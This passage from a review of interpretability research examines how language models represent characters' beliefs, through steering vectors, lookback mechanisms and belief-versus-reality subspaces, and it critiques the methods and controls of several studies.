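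The backward-belief results fit this explanation quite well. Human participants got only 72% of the false-belief versions right, while the steered 13-billion-parameter chat model got both versions right on 87% of stories. The model seems unlikely to understand the characters better than people do. The steering vector was computed from BigToM's answer key, so it might instead have made the model better at giving the answers that BigToM's designers intended.

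Neither explanation easily accounts for the forward-action result. A model should predict Noor's actions better if it has a better grasp of her belief or a general tendency to pick right options. The vector may be narrower than either explanation implies, since all the completions used to make it are sentences about what somebody believes. Zhu and colleagues' forward-belief direction had the opposite pattern, with some success on forward action and none on backward belief.

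There is also some evidence that the 44-point gain did not come from a general truth signal. When Ying and colleagues steered a later Llama model with a direction for truth in all domains, its answers got slightly worse. But they obtained their direction differently and did not test it on false-belief stories.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models on BigToM's control stories, in which the event is irrelevant. They report that steering improved every model and conclude that it does not harm performance on other tasks. However, the twelve baseline scores, the twelve steered scores and all the settings are identical to those for true-belief stories in the main experiment, so the control results are probably the true-belief results repeated by mistake.

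In this control, nobody swaps the milk, so Noor's belief matches both the original state and reality, and the model can answer without considering what she knows. Even real gains here would suggest that the vector helps with questions in general, and would not favour the perspective-taking explanation.

As with the probe-based edits, a better control would ask the steered model which milk is really there when Noor has missed the swap. If the vector favours right answers, the model should answer "almond milk" at least as often as before. If it makes the model answer from Noor's perspective, "oat milk" should become more common. But the answers would stay the same if the vector helped the model work out Noor's belief only when asked about it, so a second test is necessary. Researchers could compute a vector from right and wrong answers to questions that don't involve mental states, using the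 same two-option format, and check whether it raises the belief scores just as much.

### A vector from the word "thinks"

The closest experiment to such a control used a vector that does not depend on right and wrong answers. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared two endings to the same story, each of which leaves the model to supply the location. The explicit ending is "X thinks the book is in the …", and the implicit one is "X goes to get the book from the …". Across 17 open models, the explicit ending raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories.

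Subtracting the last-token activations for the implicit endings from those for the explicit endings gave a "think vector" for OLMo 2 7B Instruct. The vector used for each of the 12 scenarios came from the other 11, so it contained no information from the story being tested. It was added or subtracted without rescaling.

At layers 10 to 12, where steering worked best, adding the vector to stories with implicit endings raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs. Subtracting it did the reverse. So the vector makes the model more inclined to answer that the character is mistaken, whatever the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from ordinary usage, since people often say "Alex thinks" when they doubt Alex is right and "Alex knows" when they don't.

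The steered Llama-2-13B-chat clearly behaves differently, since it improved on both versions at once. But the think vector shows that steering can raise a false-belief score just by making the model more likely to predict mistakes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest also checking the steered model with factual questions, but leave this to future work.

### Does emotion processing mediate the gain?

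Chulo and Joshi tested contrastive addition on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, using only false-belief stories. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Guessing between the two randomly ordered options would score 50%, so the steered model still performed below chance. The unsteered model mostly answered with what was true in the story instead of what the character believed, so almost any disturbance that made its answers more random would have raised its score.

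Chulo and Joshi's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain could be due to chance. Steering corrected 217 of the 1,000 answers, but the number of right answers rose by only 142, so it must also have made 75 right answers wrong, for a total of 292 changes. If it had changed 29.2% of the answers regardless of whether they were right, it would have corrected about 197 and made about 95 wrong, raising the score by about 10 points instead of the reported 14. The remaining four points suggest some effect beyond chance, but the think vector had such an effect too. Only a test on true-belief stories could show whether steering made answers to those stories worse.

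They also do not mention reserving any stories for testing. Their 1,000 test items must reuse BigToM's 200 stories, some of which were probably also used to make the 752 pairs of completions for the vector.

Chulo and Joshi mainly study what changes inside the model. They had Gemma write 31,500 short first-person texts illustrating 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion, and trained a linear probe for each action. For each action, they counted the layers from 10 to 20 in which the probe detected it, with and without steering. Steering raised the average count by 1.73 layers for emotion perception and 1.63 for hypothesis generation, and lowered it by 1.24 for questioning. The abstract gives different figures, such as 2.23 for emotion perception, without explanation. They conclude that emotional understanding mediates the model's theory-of-mind abilities.

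Chulo and Joshi observed that steering improved the answers and increased emotion processing, but they did not test whether emotion processing is a mediator, meaning a step through which steering improves the answers. If it is, preventing the increase should remove the improvement.

The probe shifts might not reflect any processing at all. If the researchers add αv to an activation x, a linear probe's score becomes

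w · (x + αv) + b = (w · x + b) + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for every story. It is positive whenever the steering vector points partly in the probe's direction, even if the model does nothing with the added vector. Chulo and Joshi computed vectors for layers 14 to 30, which overlap with the layers where they read the probes. Part of the reported shift could therefore come directly from the added vector.

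Researchers could test for mediation by removing from v the part that lies along the emotion probes' directions and seeing whether the gain disappears. They could also steer with that part alone. A simpler check would be to see whether the emotion probes' outputs rise more on the 217 corrected stories than on the others. The changes Chulo and Joshi highlight do not include perspective taking, although it is one of their 45 actions and the closest to the ability they want to explain.

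### Steering in conversation

If steering only helps a model choose between two listed options, it should do little for open conversation. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tested a related method on negotiation and persuasion with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the negotiations, two people divide food, water and firewood.

Li and colleagues first looked for the layers that represent the speakers' mental states. They ran the dialogue through one copy of the model and passed its activations at a chosen layer to a second copy, which answered questions such as how much each speaker wants the firewood. Activations from the earliest layers generally worked best. For the first negotiator's desires, Llama scored 41% with activations from layer 2, 22% with layer 10 and 2% with layer 24. The researchers conclude that the model encodes theory-of-mind information mainly in its early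 layers.

But activations from the earliest layers are still close to the words themselves, so the second copy could use its own layers to infer the speakers' desires from scratch. The poor results for late layers might mean only that the second copy cannot interpret activations in that form. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer, and these too did best on early layers, but people in a negotiation often state what they want, so the words alone may be enough to identify their desires. False-belief stories seem to depend on later layers. In Bortoletto and colleagues' models, protagonlist beliefs became decodable in the middle layers, and the larger Llama models got their best paired scores on forward belief when steered at layers 12 to 18.

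CoSToM's "steering" is also closer to fine-tuning than to adding a fixed vector. The researchers insert small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, into the early layers of the first copy. They adjust these weights until the second copy, which stays fixed, answers labelled questions about mental states correctly, minimising

loss = −log P(right label | activations, question)

The second copy then writes the next turn of the conversation from the adjusted activations. Three graduate students and two language models rated the replies from 0 to 1. These are the students' average ratings for 100 negotiations. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training adapters throughout a single model on the same data.

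| Model | Rating | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | CoSToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Theory-of-mind quality | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3-8B | Negotiation strategy | 0.460 | 0.560 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Theory-of-mind quality | 0.140 | 0.235 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Negotiation strategy | 0.450 | 0.515 | 0.680 |

The largest gains are in theory-of-mind quality, but that score depends partly on wording. A top score requires explicit phrases such as "You believe that", and a reply with no psychological wording gets zero, however well it fits the other person's wishes. A model trained on questions about beliefs and desires may only have learned to mention them more often.

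The strategy ratings are more informative because their rules do not require such phrases. For Llama, CoSToM scored only slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on these ratings, and GPT-5.1, one of the two model judges, rated ordinary fine-tuning slightly higher. For Qwen, all three sets of judges rated CoSToM clearly higher. The method therefore seems to improve more than the wording of some conversations, but because it learns from labelled mental states, these results do not show whether the original model was already using such information.

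Li and colleagues did not test their models on unrelated tasks. This would be worth doing, because changes in the early layers affect everything the later layers compute.

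## How a model looks up what a character believes

Steering can change a model's answer without using the process that normally produces it. To find that process, Prakash and colleagues wrote a step-by-step procedure for answering questions about a character's belief, then tested whether Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows the same steps. Their paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in final form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

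### Stories about two drinks

The method requires stories in which researchers can change one element and leave the rest intact. BigToM's stories often don't allow this. In one of them, someone opens a gate and causes a flood, so if the gate stays closed, the later sentences about the flood make no sense. Prakash and colleagues therefore built a simpler dataset, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is coffee. If the question is what she believes the bottle contains, the right answer is "unknown", because neither character sees what the other does.

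Other versions add statements about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob then knows about the coffee, but Carla still doesn't know about the beer. There are 103 possible names, 21 possible containers and 23 possible drinks.

Two features of this design limit what the results can show. First, no character in these stories holds a false belief. Carla either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so whenever the correct answer is a drink, that drink is actually in the container. Second, the prompt states the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, whereas a false-belief test normally checks whether the person taking it already understands this.

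Prakash and colleagues ran 15 models on ten batches of 100 stories. Only the first three models below exceeded 80% on both kinds of story:

| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
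| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7% | 38.8% |

In the preprint, Prakash and colleagues had reported 95.7% and 99% for Llama-3-70B. They analysed only the three successful models, and only on stories that each model answered correctly. Their results therefore concern how a model reaches correct answers and do not explain why the other twelve so often fail.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

An interchange intervention takes activations from the model's run on one story (the counterfactual) and puts them into its run on another (the original). If the answer changes, the activations at that location affect the answer, but the change doesn't show what they represent.

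Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the model with an explicit algorithm. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, such as "which drink is the answer, the first or the second?", and proposes a location in the network for each variable. Then the researcher makes the same swap in both. Suppose the variable is "second" for the original story and "first" for the counterfactual. If "first" overwrites "second", the algorithm will output the first drink of the original story. The language model should do the same when the researcher swaps the activations at the proposed location. The measure of success is

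interchange intervention accuracy = share of story pairs for which the edited model and the edited algorithm give the same answer

High accuracy supports the algorithm, but it supports any other algorithm that makes the same predictions equally well.

A full activation vector contains much besides the variable of interest, so Prakash and colleagues also looked for the smallest part of it that would do. They collected activations from 500 examples, computed the main directions in them, and trained a mask to select a few of these directions. If W projects a vector onto the selected directions, the new vector is

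h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

where h_c comes from the counterfactual story and h_o from the original. The first term inserts the counterfactual values in the chosen subspace, and the second keeps everything else. The researchers trained each mask on 80 pairs and validated it on 80 others.

Training optimizes the mask to produce the predicted answer, so finding a subspace that works would be weak evidence by itself. The whole-vector swaps are more convincing because they involve no fitting.

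### From ordering IDs to the word "coffee"

A model processes the word "coffee" in the story before it reaches the question, but it could store the information in a form that later words can retrieve. Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word beside some content, the payload. The other, the pointer, sits at a later word. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload to the later word.

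Ordinary attention is enough for this. A head at a later position t gives an earlier position s a weight proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d), where q_t = W_Q r_t and k_s = W_K r_s

Here r is the residual stream, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the dimension of the head's query and key vectors. The pointer is a part of r_t that makes the query q_t align with the key k_s computed from the address. The head then copies information from position s, including the payload.

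For Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, the proposed algorithm has four steps:

1. Each character, container and drink receives an ordering ID, a mark of whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the address "character 2, container 2" beside the payload "drink 2". At "beer", it stores the corresponding IDs for Bob's drink.
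3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the last token receives the pointer "character 2, container 2". This matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "drink 2". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself. In the answer lookback, it leads back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

In most of the tests, the counterfactual story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question stays the same, so the counterfactual answer is "tea". The layer numbers below come from the final version, and the subspace sizes come from the preprint. The preprint gives 9 and 30 directions for the answer lookback, most likely in the order shown.

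| What the swap tests | Where the activations change | Predicted answer | Layers where it works | Size of subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs | The characters and containers in the story | Beer | 20–34 | 167 |
| Binding lookback, address and payload | The two drinks | Beer | 33–38 | 14 |
| Answer lookback, pointer | The last token | Beer | 34–52 | 9 |
| Answer lookback, payload | The last token | Tea | After 56 | 30 |

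Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers at each position, so most of these subspaces are tiny. The one for ordering IDs is larger, since the mask kept a third of the available directions, of which there were at most 500.

To test ordering IDs, the researchers replace the activations at "Carla" with those from the story in which she comes first, and do the same for the other three words. They hold the activations at "beer" and "coffee" fixed. When the model processes the question, it uses the new IDs to form the pointer "character 1, container 1", but the drinks still have their old addresses, so the pointer leads to "beer". Without the freeze, the pointer and addresses should change together and still match, leaving the answer at "coffee", and the researchers indeed saw no switch to "beer". If the swap merely confused the model, it would be unlikely to produce "beer" only when the drinks'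 activations were frozen.

For the binding lookback, the counterfactual story keeps the same drinks and only reverses the two sentences. The experiment replaces the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those from the reversed story, where "beer" came second and "coffee" came first. This swaps the two words' IDs. The address "character 2, container 2" is now at "beer", so the model retrieves "beer" instead of "coffee" when asked about Carla and the cup.

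The pointer reaches the last token through the names in the question, and the researchers tested this step separately. They used the story in which Carla has tea and Bob has water and asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, to which the right answer is "unknown". When they gave "Carla" in the question the second character's ID, the model answered "water", as if the question were about Bob. This swap needed only five directions, and the corresponding swap for the container needed seven. The result shows that the model's answer depends on whom the question is about. If the model ignored Carla and reported the contents of the bottle, it would have answered "water" before the swap too.

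The two swaps at the last token are the easiest to interpret. In the middle layers, the swap changes the model's answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The inserted activations must therefore mean something like "the first drink" rather than "tea". After layer 56, the same swap produces "tea" in all 80 pairs, so by then the model has retrieved the word. Given that result, the true success rate for stories of this kind is very likely above 96%.

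The algorithm does not cover questions whose answer is "unknown", which make up two of the four possible questions about each story when there are no visibility statements. For example, the pointer for Carla and the bottle is "character 2, container 1", which matches neither address, and the published pseudocode gives no output for that case. None of the swaps described above has "unknown" as its predicted answer either. They explain quite well how Llama retrieves a drink, but not how it produces the answer that Carla does not know, though that step is closer to theory of mind than the retrieval is.

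### Who can see whom

Visibility statements require more of the model, because Bob's beliefs now depend on what Carla did. In a conference presentation, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues illustrate the test with a story about Karen and Max. Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. When asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". When the researchers replace the activations at the visibility sentences with those from a story in which Carla can observe Bob, the answer changes to "coffee".

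The inserted activations come from a story with different characters, about tea and water, so they cannot have supplied the word "coffee". They must carry more abstract information, such as "the first character can observe the second". Prakash and colleagues call this information the visibility ID.

Swapping only the visibility sentences works in layers 10 to 23, and swapping only the later tokens (the question and the start of the answer) works after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither swap works alone, but swapping both sets of tokens works from layer 10 onwards. The researchers explain the gap by a third lookback, the visibility lookback. By layer 24, the model has copied the visibility ID to the later tokens as a pointer and kept a copy at the visibility sentence as an address. If only one is swapped, the pointer and address don't match, so the model retrieves nothing.

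A simpler explanation also fits these results. The model may copy the visibility information directly to the later tokens, a little in each layer from 24 to 31. Halfway through, neither place would hold enough of the information for swapping it alone to change the answer, but swapping both would work in all of these layers. Researchers could test which explanation is right by swapping only the proposed pointer and checking whether attention moves to a different sentence.

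Prakash and colleagues also could not determine what the visibility lookback retrieves. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences and restored it from different layers. Accuracy dropped when they blocked either the first visibility sentence or the story sentence about the second character, and it stayed low beyond layer 15, especially when they blocked both. The characters' ordering IDs are in place by about that layer, so something else must be moving between these sentences. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model then uses to find the right drink.

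If this speculation is right, the model answers the question about Karen by substituting Max for her and looking up what he poured into the jar. This always works in CausalToM, but it would fail in a story where Max misreads a label and Karen, watching him, reads it correctly. Such a story would be a good test of the speculation and of whether the model represents Karen's belief separately from Max's.

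### Entity tracking or belief tracking

Without visibility statements, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The ordering IDs and the first two lookbacks could therefore be part of a general system for tracking who did what. Earlier work on entity binding (keeping track of which things in a text belong together) makes this likely.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model links each box in a text to its contents by giving both the same abstract label, called a binding ID. If the text says that box Z contains coffee and box M contains a stone, the model would answer a question about box Z by finding the item with box Z's label. In their experiments, replacing an item's activations with those of a different item made the model bind the box to the new item. Swapping the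 positions of the two items' activations didn't change the pairs, because the labels moved with the activations.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a subspace of the activations primarily encodes the order in which boxes and items appear, and that this subspace causally affects binding. The ordering IDs in CausalToM come from this study. The result is compatible with the finding that position doesn't matter, because a label that encodes the order of first appearance can still move with the activations when a researcher moves them. None of these experiments involved anyone's beliefs. Steele and colleagues treat the lookback as a development of this work, and they argue that the value it retrieves ends up in a subspace that the model also uses for questions about reality (see the next section).

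The visibility result requires more than entity binding. Looking up what Karen poured can never produce "coffee", because Max poured it, so the model has to combine the drink with a relation between the two characters. It also has to use the sentence that says whether the character in question can observe the other. When Bob can observe Carla but Carla cannot observe Bob, the same story requires a different answer for each, so a rule that responds only to the words "can observe" would often fail.

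Even so, the relation may not be specific to minds. Because the prompt states the rules, the task resembles a database in which some users have permission to view other users' records. Researchers could replace "Carla can observe Bob's actions" with "Carla has a key to Bob's locker", ask what Carla can take out, and repeat the activation swaps. If activations from one kind of story worked in the other, the visibility lookback would be a general mechanism for conditional access. The lookback alone would then be poor evidence for a specialised ability, though this would not rule out theory of mind, since people presumably also use general memory to track each other's beliefs.

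Prakash and colleagues describe their findings as strong evidence for a systematic solution to belief tracking. The title of their presentation limits the claim to "simple" tasks, and they conclude there that models appear to follow a coherent algorithm instead of relying on memorisation. The swaps support this conclusion, because a model that had memorised answers to familiar stories should not switch to the other drink when an ordering ID changes. But a systematic procedure can still rely on something as superficial as which drink the story mentions first.

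### Back to Noor's milk

This possibility matters for BigToM. Its stories do contain false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the swaps on them with Llama-3-70B. In one test, the counterfactual is an unrelated story whose right answer, "thrilling plot", is the first of its two states. The original is a version of Noor's story whose right answer, "almond milk", is the second. Swapping the last token between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", and swapping it after layer 59 changed it to "thrilling plot". These ranges closely match those for CausalToM.

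They also paired false-belief stories with true-belief ones. Swapping the sentence about whether the character notices the change reversed the answer up to layer 17, swapping only the question reversed it after layer 26, and swapping both reversed it in all layers. Information about what Noor saw therefore controls which milk the model names, in both directions.

The BigToM swap results are compatible with the wording rule from the first section, which picks the first milk if the text contains "does not see" and the second milk otherwise. The sentence about what Noor sees would supply a mark meaning "did not see", which would select "first" or "second", and the answer lookback would fetch the corresponding word. A fairer test would use stories in which the order of mention doesn't predict which state is original. For instance, a story could open with the almond milk now in the pitcher and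 then explain that oat milk was there before.

The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary. They could not replicate every experiment, and the subspaces for the same variable differed significantly between the two datasets. For example, the last token carries the ordering ID of the right answer in both datasets, but along different directions. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt reported that they could transplant binding IDs between entirely different tasks. The reason for this discrepancy is unclear. A model might have many versions of the same mechanism, or the fitted masks might have picked up features peculiar to each dataset.

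### Other models and longer stories

Prakash and colleagues ran the most direct replications themselves, repeating the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and found the same sequence of steps. They swapped only whole vectors in these models, because searching for subspaces took too much compute. The mechanism therefore appears in several models from more than one company, but the evidence that it uses small subspaces comes only from Llama-3-70B.

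A story with only two drinks is a lenient test because any change that makes the model switch from the right drink to the other one will produce the predicted answer. A third drink would show whether the model chose the drink that the pointer indicates or just some other drink. All three models could answer questions about three characters, three containers and three drinks without visibility statements, and swaps on Qwen2.5-14B again supported the binding and answer lookbacks. With visibility statements, none of the models solved the three-character version consistently, so nobody knows whether the visibility lookback extends beyond two people.

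Ordering IDs themselves become unreliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The original question asks what Tim loves. In the counterfactual list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. The researchers insert the last token's activations from the counterfactual into the original, which gives three possible outcomes:

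| What the activations carry | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The position of the answer ("second") | Jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer ("pie") | Pie |

With 20 people in the list, position determined the answer at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour. The model relied more on the name and on direct pointers there, and when position played a part, the answer was often a neighbour of the right one. An algorithm combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

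The same comparison helps explain the swap at the last token in CausalToM. If the inserted activations had carried the name "Carla", the model would have looked her up in the original story and answered "coffee". It answered "beer", so the model does seem to rely mainly on position in these stories. But each story has only two drinks, and position works best for the first and last items. In a story with a dozen characters, a model would probably rely much more on names, and the algorithm would need the other two mechanisms as well.

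### Beliefs about beliefs

A lookback address in CausalToM contains one character and one container, so it cannot represent a nested belief, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined nested beliefs in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B.

They first point out that a question with many names can be easy. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and everyone knows that the others are watching. Then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" requires only the cake's last location. You and colleagues therefore wrote questions in which each added name brings in a different event. Without extended reasoning, four frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief and 20.0% on questions with four names. (Reasoning raised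 the average for four names to about 60% on the narrative versions of the stories.)

Wrong answers were often correct for a shorter question, one with fewer names. On four-name questions, this was true of 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's. To find out where the answers came from, You and colleagues blocked the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. When a model answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the decisive event lowered the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Blocking paragraphs relevant only to a shorter question had much less effect. When a model gave the answer to a shorter question, blocking the paragraph for that question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other.

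These errors look like lookups that end at the wrong place. You et al. also found that information about each character travels directly from the name to the last token, as it does in CausalToM. But they did not test for ordering IDs, pointers or addresses, so their results support lookbacks only indirectly.

They also built a program that answers nested questions from a list of who observed each event and who knew about it. It searches the whole list separately for Amy's belief, for Amy's belief about Ben's, and so on. When You and colleagues replaced this search with a chain of lookups of single characters' beliefs, accuracy fell by 39.9 points on average. A model that repeated the lookback from CausalToM once for each name would probably fail similarly, because what Amy thinks Ben believes depends on what she saw him see, which is not part of Ben's own belief.

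## How a model keeps belief apart from reality

No character in CausalToM is ever wrong about a drink, so the lookback experiments cannot show how a model handles a belief that conflicts with the facts. Two preprints from July 2026 by Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han address that case. In the first, they propose that a model holds an attributed value, such as the colour Anna thinks a cup is, in one small subspace called the value slot, and that another subspace at the question, called the router, selects whether the model reports the belief or reality. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extends the account to paintings, hypothetical situations and the past.

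### One cup, two colours

The main test item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or just "The cup is", and the model fills in the colour. The correct answer is blue for the first ending and red for the second. When the ending is just "The cup is", the models mostly name the real colour.

The swaps use open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B). Without examples, the base versions tended to repeat whichever colour came last. Four worked examples before the test item mostly fixed this, and the models then answered 82–98% of the belief questions and 97–100% of the reality questions correctly. The examples use different verbs and sentence patterns from the test item, so a model could not simply learn from them to copy the colour that follows a certain phrase.

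Steele and colleagues control for recency by randomising the order of the two sentences and comparing accuracy between the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% on a related task, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between the orders. They control for copying by always including two colours in the items that contrast belief with reality. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on a harder belief task when it mentioned only one colour, but 28% when it mentioned two.

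These controls do not rule out a simple strategy. Anna's name occurs in one sentence of the story and in only one of the questions, so a model can answer that question by finding the sentence about Anna and reporting the colour it mentions. The item therefore tests whether a model can keep two stated colours apart, not whether it can work out what someone believes.

### Learning which directions to swap

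The experiments are interchange interventions. Researchers have to choose which part of the activations to copy from one input (the donor) to the other, and single neurons are often the wrong choice. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Each of its two hidden neurons mixes the inputs, as a 20° rotation of the pair would.

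Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher replaces the first neuron's value with its value for the inputs 1 and 1. If that neuron represented the first input, the answer would change to "yes", but it stays "no". The swap works if the researcher undoes the rotation first and reapplies it afterwards, because without the rotation the first coordinate is exactly the first input.

In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it. If h_o is the original activation vector and h_d the donor's, the edited vector is

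h_new = h_o + R Rᵀ (h_d − h_o)

where the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, typically eight in these experiments. Only the part of the difference that lies along those directions moves across. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts R to minimise

loss = − average of log P(target answer | h_new)

For the value slot, the target is the donor's colour. If the donor item is about a red cup and the original is about a blue one, the search looks for the directions whose swap makes the model answer "red". This search can use any directions, so it has more freedom to find something that works than Prakash and colleagues had when they selected from directions they had computed beforehand.

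Steele and colleagues then apply the learned directions, unchanged, to another kind of question. They express the result as

transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect)

where the random effect comes from swapping a random subspace of the same size. A transfer of 1 means that the subspace controls the other question as fully as the one it was trained on. The test items are separate from the items used to learn R.

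### Stated and inferred beliefs

A story can state a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or leave the reader to infer it. In one story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben." Carol should think the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each on the other kind of belief. In the base models, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for inferred beliefs still controlled stated ones (0.89), but transfer from stated to inferred beliefs dropped to 0.47.

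They conclude that the two kinds of belief are, to a first approximation, one representation, but the geometry suggests a looser relation. Three of the eight directions in each subspace have rough counterparts in the other, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 (angles of 54° to 58°), and the rest are almost perpendicular. The overlap is much greater than chance would produce in a space of thousands of dimensions. Transfer can still be high, because an answer may flip once enough of the donor's colour has moved across.

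The next experiment changes only the text. When the belief had to be inferred, reversing whom Carol sees changed the answer in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the story stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in every case for both Qwen models and in 95% of cases for Mistral. The models' answers therefore depend on what the story says a character perceived when the belief is inferred, but hardly at all when it is stated.

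Steele and colleagues attribute the inference to the lookback that Prakash and colleagues found, but they did not look for it inside their own models. A rule such as "name the colour used by the person after 'sees'" would also produce the 99%. Such a rule has more trouble explaining a small test of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 80 items, in which the story stated a character's belief about an object's colour and someone then repainted the object. If the character saw the repainting, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. If the character did not see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time.

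### The value slot

Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained on belief questions moved the answers to reality questions almost as strongly, and that a subspace trained on reality questions had a similar effect on belief answers. This is evidence against a special format for beliefs, because directions that control Anna's colour should then have little effect on the real one. Average transfer was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. With materials instead of colours, it was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B.

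How surprising this result is depends on where the swap takes place, which the two papers describe differently. The first preprint refers to "the answer token" and "the moment of answering", while the companion refers to the "answer-relevant value token", which suggests the colour word in the story. A swap at the moment of answering would almost inevitably produce this result, since directions that make a model write "red" should do so whatever the question was. A swap at the colour word is more informative, but the result is still not very surprising, because "red" means the same thing in both sentences. Either way, the value slot holds a colour and does not itself mark that colour as somebody's belief.

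### The router

Something else must then determine which colour the model reports. To find it, Steele and colleagues took donor texts about a different object in a third colour. Suppose that in the original item Anna believes the cup is blue, the cup is actually red, and the text ends with "The cup is". The unedited model answers "red". In the donor text, someone believes a hat is green. A swap at the last token would change the answer to "green" if it carried a colour, or to "blue" if it carried only an instruction to report the belief.

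The answer changed to "blue" in every case, never to the donor's colour. A second router subspace did the reverse, changing belief answers to the real colour. When the researchers applied each router to the other's task, it recovered at most 28% of the effect in Qwen and at most 1% in Mistral and OLMo-2. The two routers are also nearly perpendicular, with a top cosine of 0.19 to 0.28. A router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

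To find out whether the models rely on the routers when nobody interferes, Steele and colleagues deleted one router at a time from ordinary runs in two models, by setting the activations along its directions to zero:

| Model | Question | Correct before | Correct after removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | What Anna thinks | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | What is true | 100.0% | 2.2% |
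| Qwen2.5-7B | What Anna thinks | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | What is true | 77% | 2% |

Removing the other router or a random subspace had little effect. This is the best evidence in either preprint that the model uses what the search found. Deleting the reality router made the models switch to Anna's colour, which is puzzling because they name the real colour when a question has no marker. The deletion should have returned them to that default and left most reality answers correct. Zero may not be a neutral value along these directions, so setting them to zero could push the selection the other way instead of erasing it. Replacing the component with its average over both kinds of question would be a gentler test.

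The items also contain only one believer and two colours, so a subspace that meant "use the sentence that isn't about reality" would pass all of these tests. If a second character, Ben, believed the cup was green, the model would also have to select whose belief to report. The closest test to this is in an appendix, with items about what one character thinks another believes. These items have three different values, and in Qwen2.5-14B such nested beliefs had a separate router, which did not affect the router for simple beliefs.

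### What a perfect probe leaves open

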